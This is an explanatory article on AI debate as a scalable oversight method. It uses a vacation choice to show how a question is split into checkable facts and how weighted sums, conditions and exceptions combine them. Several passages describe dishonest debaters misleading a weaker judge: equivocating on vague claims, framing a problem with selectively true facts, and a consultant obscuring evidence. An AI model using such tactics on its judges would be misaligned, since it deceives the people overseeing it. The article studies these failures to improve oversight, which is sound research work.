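# Splitting a hard question into checkable facts and combining rules for AI debate

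## AI debate and the vacation question

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which one wins. The judge is a person or a weaker model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), it is still one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check unaided.

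People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and can judge others they can't perform, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point them out, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might any criticism of that criticism. Irving and colleagues proposed letting two systems keep criticising each other's arguments until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle.

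The word "debate" also refers to a different technique, in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. In AI debate, a judge's verdict decides the outcome, not a vote.

### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
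3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge's instruction for step 4 could be as simple as rewarding whoever said "the most useful true thing". The verdict is the training signal. Two copies of one model can play both sides, which keeps them evenly matched, and another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts so that a person doesn't have to read every transcript. After training, the developer can stop after step 2 and use the answer. The hope is that, after long practice at defending its answers, the model will start with one it could defend.

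Step 2 matters more than it seems to. Irving and colleagues ran a small test with images of handwritten digits, in which one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. With four pixels revealed, the honest debater won 85.2% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 59.7% when the liar could leave the digit open and adapt. For comparison, the same classifier identified 48.2% of digits from four pixels picked at random.

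The method rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a game in which the debaters can see a photograph and the judge can't. Alice says the photograph shows a cat and a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, who is lying, says it shows a dog in the grass and the green thing is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, so Bob needs another explanation to defend his first one. Each new explanation adds claims that have to fit with everything around them, and eventually one of those claims depends on a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. When people played this game informally, the honest side usually won.

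That example is encouraging but rather easy. Irving and colleagues say that the claim is empirical and could hold in one setting and fail in another. Where it fails, training would reward the better liar. The judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result in its title from experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries.

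An alternative to debate is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier studies in which judges did worse with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. Where the consultants and judges were people, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence, which an opposing debater would have a strong reason to point out.

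### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues explain the game with an example that needs no technical knowledge. The question is "Where should I go on vacation?", and the judge is the person taking the vacation.

Alice opens with Alaska. The judge learns very little from this alone, since there may be a better place that nobody has mentioned. Bob answers with Bali. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could end here, and with perfect play those two moves would find the best destination. If Alice named anything less than the best, Bob would win by naming something better, so she can only be safe by naming the best destination herself.

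Real judges can't rank destinations so reliably. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches back to Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins.

The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a bad signal for stopping. A judge who felt sure after Bob's first move would have forgotten about the passport, and one who felt sure after Alice's objection would not have known about the expedited service.

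Alice can't drop Alaska and propose Hawaii. Hawaii might be an excellent choice, since it is warm and inside the United States, but Alice claimed Alaska, Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, and a debater who changes position loses. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument, which the method depends on, though it would be silly in a conversation between friends.

### How one line of argument can stand for the rest

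In that exchange, neither side mentioned Bali's beaches, the jet lag, the price of the flight or many other things they could have raised. A debate follows one path through a tree of every statement either side could make, every possible reply, every reply to those replies, and so on. The whole tree is far too large to show to anyone.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) contains a second path through the same tree. This time the Alaska side objects that Bali is far too hot. The Bali side answers that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska side replies that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer. The Bali side points out that it is January, so Alaska loses again.

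A judge who sees only the passport debate can still learn something about the heat, if Alice is a strong debater. A strong debater can predict which objections are likely to win and will choose the most promising one. If Alice's best objection fails, the ones she left unused would most likely have failed too, so the judge has some evidence that heat and jet lag don't rule out Bali, even though nobody argued about them. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good, because that depends on all the ways the game could continue. But the amateur can count the score at the end, and a single game between two strong players is evidence about the opening. In an idealised version with perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle a very large class of problems called PSPACE.

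The strength of the inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice is weak, a failed objection may show only that she picked the wrong one. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI who had run debate experiments with human players, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a winning transcript is evidence for the answer only on the assumption that the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered. Someone who reads one debate about Bali between two poorly trained models therefore learns something about passports but little about where to go. Even a strong debater may know that an argument contains an error somewhere and still be unable to find it.

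So most of the confidence has to come from knowing how the debaters were likely to play after many rounds of training, rather than from the transcript.

### The same question in pieces

In that interview Barnes also suggested approaching the vacation question by asking what you would need to know in order to choose, rather than pitting two destinations against each other. You would need to know which climates you like, how expensive the flights are, whether you need a passport for each place, and whether yours is ready. If you could hand these sub-questions to copies of yourself, one would look up fares, another climates, and a third travel restrictions, and you would put their answers together. Any copy whose job was too hard could call on copies of its own.

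Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person takes a question, thinks of a useful sub-question and puts it to the current model. After a few rounds, the person answers the original question, and the model trains on that answer. At first the model's replies are random and the person does all the work. Then the model learns the easy answers, the person uses those to build slightly harder ones, and the model learns these too. The method requires only that a person with several copies of the model does at least slightly better than one copy alone. On five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network, it learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. A hand-written program split the questions in those tests,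 so they don't show whether people can split messier ones.

The factored cognition hypothesis concerns whether hard questions in general can be split like this. The thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research organisation that studied the idea, starts with what you can find out in 15 minutes at a computer. You then get 100 assistants, each a copy of you with its own 15 minutes, whose answers come back instantly. Each assistant gets 100 more, which makes 10,000 at the second level. The hypothesis is that such a team could solve complex problems by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained tasks, which someone could do without knowing the larger problem. Looking up a fare to Bali is such a task, but deciding whether the trip would be restful probably isn't, at least without more splitting. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes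 an early trial in late 2018 in which 103 volunteers worked on 40 programming puzzles, each passing the work on after ten minutes, and solved four. In the longest chain, a mistake in one line of code survived to the last of 41 players. The volunteers were inexperienced and spread thinly over the puzzles, so this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, but it does show that an error in one piece can remain uncorrected no matter how many people work on it afterwards.

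Debate and amplification both have AI systems help a person with the parts of a question. Amplification gives each sub-question to an independent copy of the AI with no stake in the outcome, while debate gives it to a debater who is trying to win. This competition lets debate take fewer steps. If a person can compare only two destinations at a time, amplification needs six layers of comparisons to find the best of 64, while a debate needs two moves. The person in a debate also doesn't have to think of the right sub-questions, because the debaters have a motive to find them. Irving and colleagues add that amplification could gain the same advantages by training the part of the system that asks the questions to catch out the part that answers them.

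Bob could support his answer, that Bali is the better trip, with three smaller claims, or *sub-claims*: that the traveller can enter the country on the planned date, that Bali's January weather suits the traveller better than Alaska's, and that the trip is affordable. The first splits again, into the departure date and the time that the expedited service takes. The judge can look both of these up, so they are *leaf facts*, sub-claims small enough to check directly. The question and all its sub-claims, down to the leaf facts, form a *decomposition tree*. Its width is the number of sub-claims at each step, and its depth is the number of steps. The decomposition tree is closely related to the last section's tree of possible statements and replies, but it shows what supports an answer rather than how a game about it might go.

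A tree of facts needs a *combining rule*, which technical papers call an aggregator or aggregation function, to turn the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the larger claim. The vacation question needs more than one. Flight and hotel prices add up, so a cheap hotel can make up for an expensive flight. But a traveller without a passport can't cross the border, however cheap the hotel is. Irving and colleagues' procedure for weighing many considerations lets one debater state a summary and the other challenge any part of it, until the dispute has shrunk to a single point. They noted from the start that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it isn't clear whether it gives the right result in general.

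Anyone who sets up a debate this way has to decide beforehand where to split the question, how to combine the answers, and how to check them. Splitting off "What does the flight cost?" leads quickly to something the judge can look up, but "Would I enjoy Bali?" may not. How to combine the answers depends partly on values. Christiano and colleagues make this point about two competing designs for a city's transit system, where someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh the benefits. Similarly, only the traveller can say how much extra warmth is worth a longer flight. Checking involves deciding which leaf facts the judge will look at, who chooses them, and how far the verdict on one fact, such as one about a passport, should determine the verdict on Bali.

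## Splitting a question into facts a judge can check

To prepare the vacation question for a debate, someone has to turn it into facts that the traveller can check. That takes five steps.

1. Fix what the question means.
2. List the considerations that could change the answer.
3. Separate the facts from the preferences.
4. Split each consideration into smaller claims.
5. Stop when every piece is a leaf fact.

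An organiser can split the question into checkable facts beforehand, or the debaters can do it as they argue. Either way, a problem at a late step often means going back to an earlier one.

### Fixing the question

"Where should I go on vacation?" leaves out the date, length and point of departure, so two debaters who fill these gaps differently can both be right. In one of the earlier arguments, the Alaska side lost because it praised the Alaskan summer when the month was January. A fuller question would have prevented this. Suppose today is 4 January and the traveller, who lives in the United States, has a week free from 25 January. Once the debaters have named their destinations, the question becomes "Would this traveller prefer a week in Bali or a week in Alaska, leaving on 25 January?"

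Early debates between people showed that an unclear question can mislead listeners. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a debate about whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. A layperson who was there throughout believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question in a simple way, which the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, the organisers let the judge ask questions during the debate. In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report a related problem with physics puzzles. While preparing the dishonest side's case, they sometimes found that the question was underspecified and that the supposedly wrong answer was quite reasonable. This suggests testing a question before the debate by trying to argue honestly for the answer thought to be wrong. If that is easy,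 the question probably needs rewriting.

### Considerations, facts and preferences

A consideration belongs on the list if some plausible finding about it would change the choice. The argument tree in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* contains four objections to going to Bali: it is too hot, the flight takes longer, the traveller has no passport, and the traveller hates jet lag. Each objection has replies. For example, the extra flying time is insignificant compared with the length of the trip, and medication can help with jet lag, though it needs a prescription or may not have worked for this traveller before. If the reply about flying time is right, that item can come off the list, but the passport has to stay because it could still change the choice.

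The debaters will supply plenty of considerations, but a longer list isn't always better. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) tested splitting claims that contain numbers into sub-questions and found that this made a model's verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and distracted the model.

Facts are hard to separate from values. "Bali is too hot" combines a temperature with a limit that only the traveller can set. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that values are entangled with so many facts that nobody can cleanly separate the two when modelling values. Its example is a rule that refers to gender. To follow the rule, a system has to recognise gender, and several commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men failed on up to 34% of black women. A system with the right values could therefore still act wrongly because of a factual mistake. Similarly,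 "I want a restful week" depends on what tires the traveller, and the traveller may be wrong about that.

So the separation will be incomplete. A reasonable aim is to take out everything the traveller could look up and leave a short question about preference. "Bali is too hot" becomes "What is the average daytime high there in January?" and "Is that hotter than you want?" People often can't state the rules behind their preferences but can judge particular cases, so it helps to make the second question concrete. "Would you take a hot week with frequent rain over a week of snow?" is easier to answer than "How much do you value warmth?" Facts can still bear on the answer. If jet lag medication has failed before, that is evidence about how much the traveller would mind the flight.

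A medical statement can be right in general and wrong for the person asking. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) divided answers to medical questions into 2,524 short passages and had annotators label each one twice, once as a general statement and once as applied to the patient who asked. The two labels differed for 124 passages, or 4.9%. Annotators also agreed with each other less about the patient (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the general statement (0.66), which suggests that judgements about the patient are less reliable.

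### Tests for a leaf fact

*CLATTER* (2025), a paper on detecting unsupported statements in AI-written text, defines an atomic proposition as one that a document can show to be true or false and that can't be divided into smaller facts that could be true or false separately. By this strict standard, "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" contains five facts, one of them that the motorcycle is blue. A statement in a debate needs to meet only the first condition. "The room includes breakfast and has a fan" contains two facts, but splitting them doesn't help because the traveller can check both on one page.

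A leaf fact has to pass three other tests. First, the judge must be able to see it or look it up. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a coin flip that only the debaters have seen, where argument is useless because the judge has nothing to check. A judge can look up an airline's fare, but not whether "Bali has a relaxed atmosphere".

The wording must also have only one reasonable meaning. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters exploited vague claims. The debater says that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is true only in one sense and implies Y only in another. Whichever half the opponent attacks, the debater adopts the sense that makes that half hold. One physics debate was about what happens when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub. A debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the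 remaining ice does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together doesn't, and the spill depends on the total.

Bob could do the same with "You can get a passport in two weeks". That may mean two weeks from when the passport office receives the application, which could be true, or two weeks from today until the traveller has the passport, which is what the trip requires. A good leaf fact names the place, the date and the measure. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of France's population, which is 64.5 million as of 2026 without the overseas departments. If the date or the exclusion is missing, a checker may compare the number with the wrong figure.

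Finally, the judge must be able to tell if a debater misreports the fact. In the game with the hidden photograph, the revealed pixel was the only part that couldn't be a lie. A truthfully quoted sentence from Wikipedia had a similar role in OpenAI's written debates between experts. In the vacation example, the traveller should open the weather table rather than accept Bob's summary of it. An average that Bob worked out from twelve websites fails this test unless the traveller can repeat the calculation.

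### The vacation question as a tree

With these tests, the Bali side of the tree comes out as follows.

| Consideration | Piece | Leaf fact | Where the judge checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel cost | Flight | The cheapest return fare, out on 25 January and back on 1 February | The airline's booking page |
| | Lodging | The total charge for one named hotel on those nights | The hotel's booking page |
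| | Food | The price of a set meal at a named restaurant nearby | The restaurant's menu |
| | Documents | The fees for a passport, expedited service and any visa | The two governments' websites |
| Climate | Temperature | The average daytime high in Denpasar, Bali's capital, for the month of travel | A weather service's table |
| | Rain | The average number of rainy days there for the same month | The same table |
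| | Month | The trip starts in January | The booking |
| Feasibility | Passport | The time from application to delivery with expedited service | The passport office's website |
| | Dates | The traveller is free from 25 January, three weeks from today | The traveller's calendar |

Alaska needs the same kinds of facts from the same kinds of source, except that an American can travel there without a passport. The month has its own row because it determines which line of the weather table applies. Food is the weakest leaf because one menu is little evidence of what a week of meals would be like, and it would need more splitting if the two totals were close. The table leaves out whether a wetter but warmer week is better, because that is for the traveller to decide.

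No consideration here has more than four pieces. Barnes and colleagues set a similar limit for each round of their debates: two to four supporting claims and at most 250 characters for the whole argument. They also let a debater object either to a single claim or to how the claims fit together. A split needs both kinds of check, because a tree with nine true leaf facts can still be a bad one.

### How a split fails

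The table leaves out jet lag. If the traveller remembers a miserable week after the last long flight, they might hesitate even when every leaf fact favours Bali. When a judge accepts all the pieces and still has a reason to reject the conclusion, a consideration is probably missing. One way to look for one in advance is to assume that every leaf fact is favourable and try to describe a trip that would still be a mistake.

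Automatic methods omit things too. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) show how one method split a passage about a Russian fighter aircraft. It kept the delays, the budget and the doubts about the engine but dropped the factors on which the aircraft's success would depend. Splitting can also lose the link between pieces. As Iqbal and colleagues point out, splitting "A because B" into A and B hides the error when each is plausible but B isn't the reason for A. Similarly, in *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), a pilot study of AI-written database queries, human reviewers judged 96.9% of 258 sub-questions valid, but the final queries could still go wrong when the system combined the pieces.

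Overlapping pieces count one fact twice. If the climate part listed both rainy days and hours of sunshine, a wet January would count against Bali twice. You can spot an overlap when a single change in the world alters two leaves for the same reason. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. Their method can attach "played for Corinthians" to each trophy, which produces four units of information from a sentence that contains three, so they merge duplicates before scoring. The passport appears twice in the vacation table without overlapping, because its fee affects the cost and its delivery date affects whether the trip can happen.

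Some pieces are as hard as the whole question. A judge can recognise that "Would I enjoy Bali?" is one of them, because answering it means going through climate, cost and jet lag all over again. The problem is harder to spot when the pieces look simpler but the judge knows less about them. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes cases where a model answered a question correctly when asked directly, but couldn't supply the intermediate facts, even when given a correct split. Similarly, a traveller may be sure of disliking Alaska in January without knowing its average temperature. A weather table would supply the temperature, but where there is nothing to look up, the split has made the question harder.

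The most troublesome failure is a misleading framing made up entirely of true facts. In the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues often saw the dishonest side break the problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were individually true. The honest side seemed to do worse when it spent its time attacking those claims than when it put forward its own argument. Alice could reduce the vacation question to flying time, paperwork and time-zone changes, which all favour Alaska but don't address what the traveller would enjoy after landing. Checking the facts more carefully won't expose this, but a second tree, built independently, might. If two sets of true facts favour different destinations, at least one of the framings leaves out something important.

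There doesn't seem to be a general guarantee against this failure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, notes that a claim can follow logically from its premises and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. The literature it covers has no criterion that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when the claim is split into atomic parts. This is less of a concern for arithmetic. VeriFin, a system in the survey, checks financial claims against filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

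*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) turns some of these concerns into scores. It scores each sub-claim for verifiability, faithfulness to the original and clarity, and the whole set for coverage and uniqueness. Coverage should catch missing pieces and uniqueness should catch overlaps. But the scores take the original sentence as given, so they can't show whether it framed the matter fairly.

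### How finely to split

Researchers in automated fact-checking have tested fine and coarse splits on a large scale. A typical system splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each, uses a model called a verifier to rule on them, and combines the rulings. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when a claim has two well-supported parts and one false part, the support for the two can lead the verifier to overlook the evidence against the third. The false part is easier to catch when the verifier checks it separately.

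Splitting claims into facts has had mixed results. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting raised the F1 score on numerical claims by 31.6%, but that splits that were too fine or too coarse caused some errors. The F1 score combines how many of the relevant cases a system finds with how often its findings are right. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four facts and found almost no change for GPT-4 and no consistent gain for specialised verifiers, at two to four times the cost.

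Hu and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement. They ran three splitting methods with three verifiers on four collections of text, from single claims of about 34 tokens (words or parts of words) to chatbot answers of about 350. Strength made a large difference. On claims from Wikipedia, the finest split produced 3.9 pieces per claim. It raised the balanced accuracy of a weak verifier from 54.8% to 56.9%, where guessing would give 50%, but lowered that of a stronger one from 80.0% to 71.1%. They describe the trade-off roughly like this:

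gain = (accuracy on pieces × chance that the split and all the searches are sound) − (accuracy on the whole × chance that one search is sound)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single search is sound 95% of the time, several searches together 85%, and the split itself 95%. For a weak judge who judges 70% of whole claims and 95% of pieces correctly, splitting raises overall accuracy from 66.5% to about 77%. But if the judge is strong, and gets 90% of whole claims and 97% of pieces right, accuracy falls from 85.5% to about 78%. The formula is only a sketch, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure its error terms separately.

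They tested the trade-off directly. They joined sentences from chatbot answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine claims and had a model split each text into a fixed number of pieces. For single claims, the F1 score fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts of five claims, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four pieces, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of pieces never exceeded the number of claims in the text. A model could also partly repair bad splits. When it reviewed the finest splits for errors and revised them, balanced accuracy on one collection rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting.

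The best size also depends on who is checking. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tested claims containing different numbers of facts and found that one verifier was most confident with single facts and another with four at a time. They then trained a splitter to produce whatever size made the verifier most confident, which raised confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on one of two datasets but barely improved on the other, so making a judge more confident doesn't guarantee more accurate judgments.

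The evidence supplied with each sub-claim may matter more than the sub-claim's size. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the passages in news articles relevant to each. Without splitting, a model judged the rumours with an F1 score of 0.564. The score was 0.627 when the model received correctly labelled sub-claims, each with its own passage. When every sub-claim came with the same full set of articles, the score was 0.587, a gain over not splitting that was too small to distinguish from chance. When the labels were also a model's guesses, it dropped to 0.434. This is a good reason for the last column of the vacation table, since a leaf fact with its own source is much more useful than one that leaves the traveller to search through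 many travel guides.

Recent work has moved towards checking somewhat larger pieces of text. Liu and colleagues found that a strong model, when given the evidence, did best checking claims whole, with an F1 score of 86.2 out of 100 against 81.1 to 85.9 for three ways of splitting them. Iqbal and colleagues regrouped 5,755 atomic medical claims into the 2,524 passages they came from. Across three datasets, the larger units worked at least as well as the atomic ones for catching false statements and needed 24% to 73% fewer calls to the verifier.

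Unlike a debate, these systems start with a finished text, so nobody has to think of the considerations, and they have no opponent to object to a bad split. Still, a debate judge is by design weak relative to the difficulty of the question, and Hu and colleagues found splitting most useful in that situation. Their results favour splitting the vacation question but stopping as soon as the traveller can check the pieces.

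Iqbal and colleagues' medical work has a usable rule for splitting statements. They keep statements together if they make sense only jointly, such as a test result and its normal range, or a conclusion and the findings behind it. They separate facts that don't support a common judgement, especially when true facts might hide a doubtful one. In the vacation tree, "two weeks" should therefore stay with "from application to delivery". The visa fee, which Bob might get wrong, should have its own line if the passport fees beside it are easy to confirm.

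## Combining the facts with sums, conditions and exceptions

Checking every leaf fact isn't enough to choose a destination, because two people who agree on all the facts can combine them differently and reach opposite answers.

### Adding up the cost

A plain sum is right when the parts share a unit and the same gain is worth exactly as much in any part. Money meets both conditions. Suppose the trip is in January and lasts ten nights rather than a week, and the traveller has a budget of $3,500. The prices and scores here are invented.

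| | Alaska | Bali |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | $450 | $1,500 |
| Lodging | $1,400 | $600 |
| Food | $700 | $350 |
| Passport | none needed | $225 |
| Total | $2,550 | $2,675 |

Bali's flight costs $1,050 more than Alaska's, but its lodging and food cost $1,150 less, so Bali would be $100 cheaper before counting the passport. Adding the cost of the passport makes Alaska cheaper by $125.

Climate doesn't come in dollars, so the traveller can't add it to these totals directly. A weighted score gets round this by putting each consideration on a numerical scale, multiplying by a weight and adding:

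total = (weight of cost × cost score) + (weight of climate × climate score)

Let the cost score be the share of the budget left over, times 100. Alaska leaves $950 of the $3,500, which gives 27.14, and Bali leaves $825, which gives 23.57. For climate, the traveller gives Alaska in January 10 out of 100 and Bali 60. With a weight of 0.4 on cost and 0.6 on climate, the totals are:

Alaska: 0.4 × 27.14 + 0.6 × 10 = 16.9

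Bali: 0.4 × 23.57 + 0.6 × 60 = 45.4

Bali wins by a wide margin.

### What a weight means

The meaning of a 0.6 weight on climate depends on the scales used to score climate and cost. One cost point here is 1% of the budget, or $35. A climate point has one and a half times the weight, so the formula makes it worth $52.50. Bali's lead of 50 climate points is therefore worth $2,625, more than the entire cost of going to Alaska. A traveller who picked 0.6 because climate felt a bit more important than money probably didn't intend to value Bali's better climate that highly.

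Alaska wins if we change the cost scale but keep the same facts, preferences and weights. A common alternative scale gives the cheapest option 100 and the most expensive 0. Alaska then scores 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, and Bali scores 0 + 0.6 × 60 = 36. A cost point is now worth only $1.25, so Bali's lead on climate is worth about $94, which is less than the $125 difference in price.

The useful question for setting weights is how much of one attribute would make up for a given loss of another. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to ask instead whether one attribute is "more important" than another, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the mathematics of decisions with several criteria.

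In a technique called even swaps, the decision-maker judges only how much of one attribute would make up for a change in another. In one example, a consultant is choosing an office. The consultant decides that having 78% of clients nearby instead of 70% would make up for five more minutes of commuting, and that 250 more square feet are worth $250 a month. Each answer replaces one office with an imaginary one that is equally good but matches the other offices on one attribute, which the consultant can then ignore. After a few swaps, two offices differ only in rent and clients. One costs $1,800 with 85% of clients nearby and the other $1,950 with 80%, so the first is better on both.

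If only cost and climate matter, one question settles the vacation choice: "Would you pay $125 more to have Bali's January weather instead of Alaska's?" A traveller who says yes should go to Bali, and can decide this without assigning any weights. Weights become useful when there are many destinations, because working out new swaps for each one would be tedious.

### When preferences add up

Even with sensible scales, a sum may be the wrong rule. An additive rule assumes that the traveller's preferences behave as if each feature of a trip had a fixed value of its own:

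the traveller likes trip x at least as much as trip y exactly when v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + … + vₙ(yₙ)

Here x₁ might be the price of trip x and v₁ the value the traveller puts on it. The values needn't follow a straight line, so the first $500 over budget could lower the value much less than the second $500. The economist Gérard Debreu and, in psychology, David Krantz and colleagues worked out when such values exist, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa applied the theory to practical decisions.

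The main requirement is preferential independence. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls a set of attributes preferentially independent of the others if the ranking of options that differ only within the set doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, if the traveller prefers a cheap hotel with a long transfer to an expensive one beside the airport, that preference should be the same in hot weather and cold. Preferential independence is mutual, as in the title of *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, when every subset of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest.

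This condition is easy to break. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so the value of each wine depends on the food. Similarly, a vacation hotel on the beach is worth a lot in dry weather and little in a week of rain, and snow is welcome to someone who has booked skiing. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes and would restructure the list. The traveller could replace "distance to the beach" and "rainy days" with "days I could spend on the beach", and may well be able to add the value of those days to that of the other considerations.

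With only two considerations, such as cost and climate, independence isn't enough. The traveller's trade-offs must also fit together in a way that mathematicians call the Thomsen condition. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between the trips in each of these pairs:

- cool weather for $2,000, or mild weather for $2,400
- cool weather for $1,500, or warm weather for $2,400

The condition then requires indifference between mild weather for $1,500 and warm weather for $2,000. Adding the two equations shows why:

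v(cool) + v($2,000) = v(mild) + v($2,400)

v(warm) + v($2,400) = v(cool) + v($1,500)

The values of cool weather and of $2,400 appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves v(warm) + v($2,000) = v(mild) + v($1,500). If a traveller clearly prefers the warm trip at $2,000 to the mild trip at $1,500, or the reverse, no sum can represent their preferences. When at least three considerations matter, the Thomsen condition need not be assumed separately, because independence then also covers trade-offs between pairs, which makes it a much stronger assumption.

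These theorems also assume that the traveller can rank all the options consistently, that the levels are fine enough to find exact matches, and that no difference is infinitely more important than another. Someone who would refuse any additional risk of malaria, whatever the saving, violates the last assumption. The assumption about exact matches fails when there are only a few options, and then even independence and the Thomsen condition together don't guarantee a sum. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a ranking of nine options that satisfies both conditions but can't come from adding values. For short lists, a computer can test the additive rule more directly by treating each of the traveller's comparisons as an inequality and searching for values that satisfy them all. If there are none, the traveller has to revise a comparison or give up the rule.

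### Conditions

Conditional rules cover facts, such as the passport, that a strength elsewhere can't make up for. In the table, a true fact counts as 1 and a false one as 0.

| Rule | Formula | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of | The lowest of the values | Every fact is necessary | The traveller has a passport, a visa and free dates |
| Any of | The highest of the values | One fact is enough | At least one of three airlines has a seat |
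| If–then | If A is true, use one rule; otherwise use another | One fact changes what another means | If the traveller will ski, snow counts in favour; otherwise it counts against |
| Cut-off | 1 if the amount is within the limit, otherwise 0 | Only the side of the limit matters | The trip costs no more than $3,500 |

Most real decisions need a mixture. The traveller could first apply an "all of" rule to find the possible trips and then compare those with a weighted score. Removing impossible trips is safer than giving them a low score. Suppose the traveller instead multiplied each trip's score by 1 if it was possible and 0 if it wasn't. An Alaskan trip $1,000 over budget would have a cost score of −28.6 and a total of about −5, so it would rank below an impossible trip to Bali, which would score 0.

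Multiplying scores acts as a condition only if one of the scores can be zero. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that any additive rule can be rewritten as a product without changing the ranking, since multiplying positive numbers amounts to adding their logarithms.

### An exception that reverses the answer

Suppose Alice accepts the prices, the scores and the weights, but points out that the traveller wants warm weather in order to lie on the beach, and January is rainy in Bali. She proposes an exception that sets Bali's climate score to 0 if rain rules out the beach. The traveller agrees, and the weather records support her claim about the rain. Bali's total drops from 45.4 to 0.4 × 23.57 + 0.6 × 0 = 9.4, so Alaska wins with its unchanged total of 16.9.

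Bali now trails on both cost and climate, so it loses whatever the weights. Before the exception, it would have won with any climate weight above about 0.07. Arguing over whether climate deserves 0.5 or 0.7 therefore can't change the result, but an argument about rain could.

Bob's best reply may be that the exception is too harsh. If the traveller would also enjoy temples and warm evenings, a wet week in Bali still has some value, and any climate score above 12.4 keeps Bali ahead. The dispute is then about what the traveller wanted from the warmth.

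There is also a problem with writing "if rain rules out the beach" as though the answer were known in advance. One way to deal with uncertainty appears in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997), which studies a method of estimating a quantity separately for each of several possible events and weighting the estimates by the events' probabilities. If p is the chance that rain rules out the beach, Bali's expected score is:

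p × 9.4 + (1 − p) × 45.4

This beats Alaska's 16.9 as long as p is below about 79%. So a forecast of "probably too wet for the beach" wouldn't be enough to reverse the answer, although it would be under the yes-or-no version of the exception.

Scores that rank guaranteed outcomes correctly may still fail when they are averaged over risks. Preferential independence covers only guaranteed outcomes. Keeney distinguishes it from utility independence, a stronger condition that also covers gambles. A cautious traveller might rank definite trips as the scores do and still refuse a trip with a 70% chance of being ruined, even if it had the best average score.

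### How climate indices treat rain and wind

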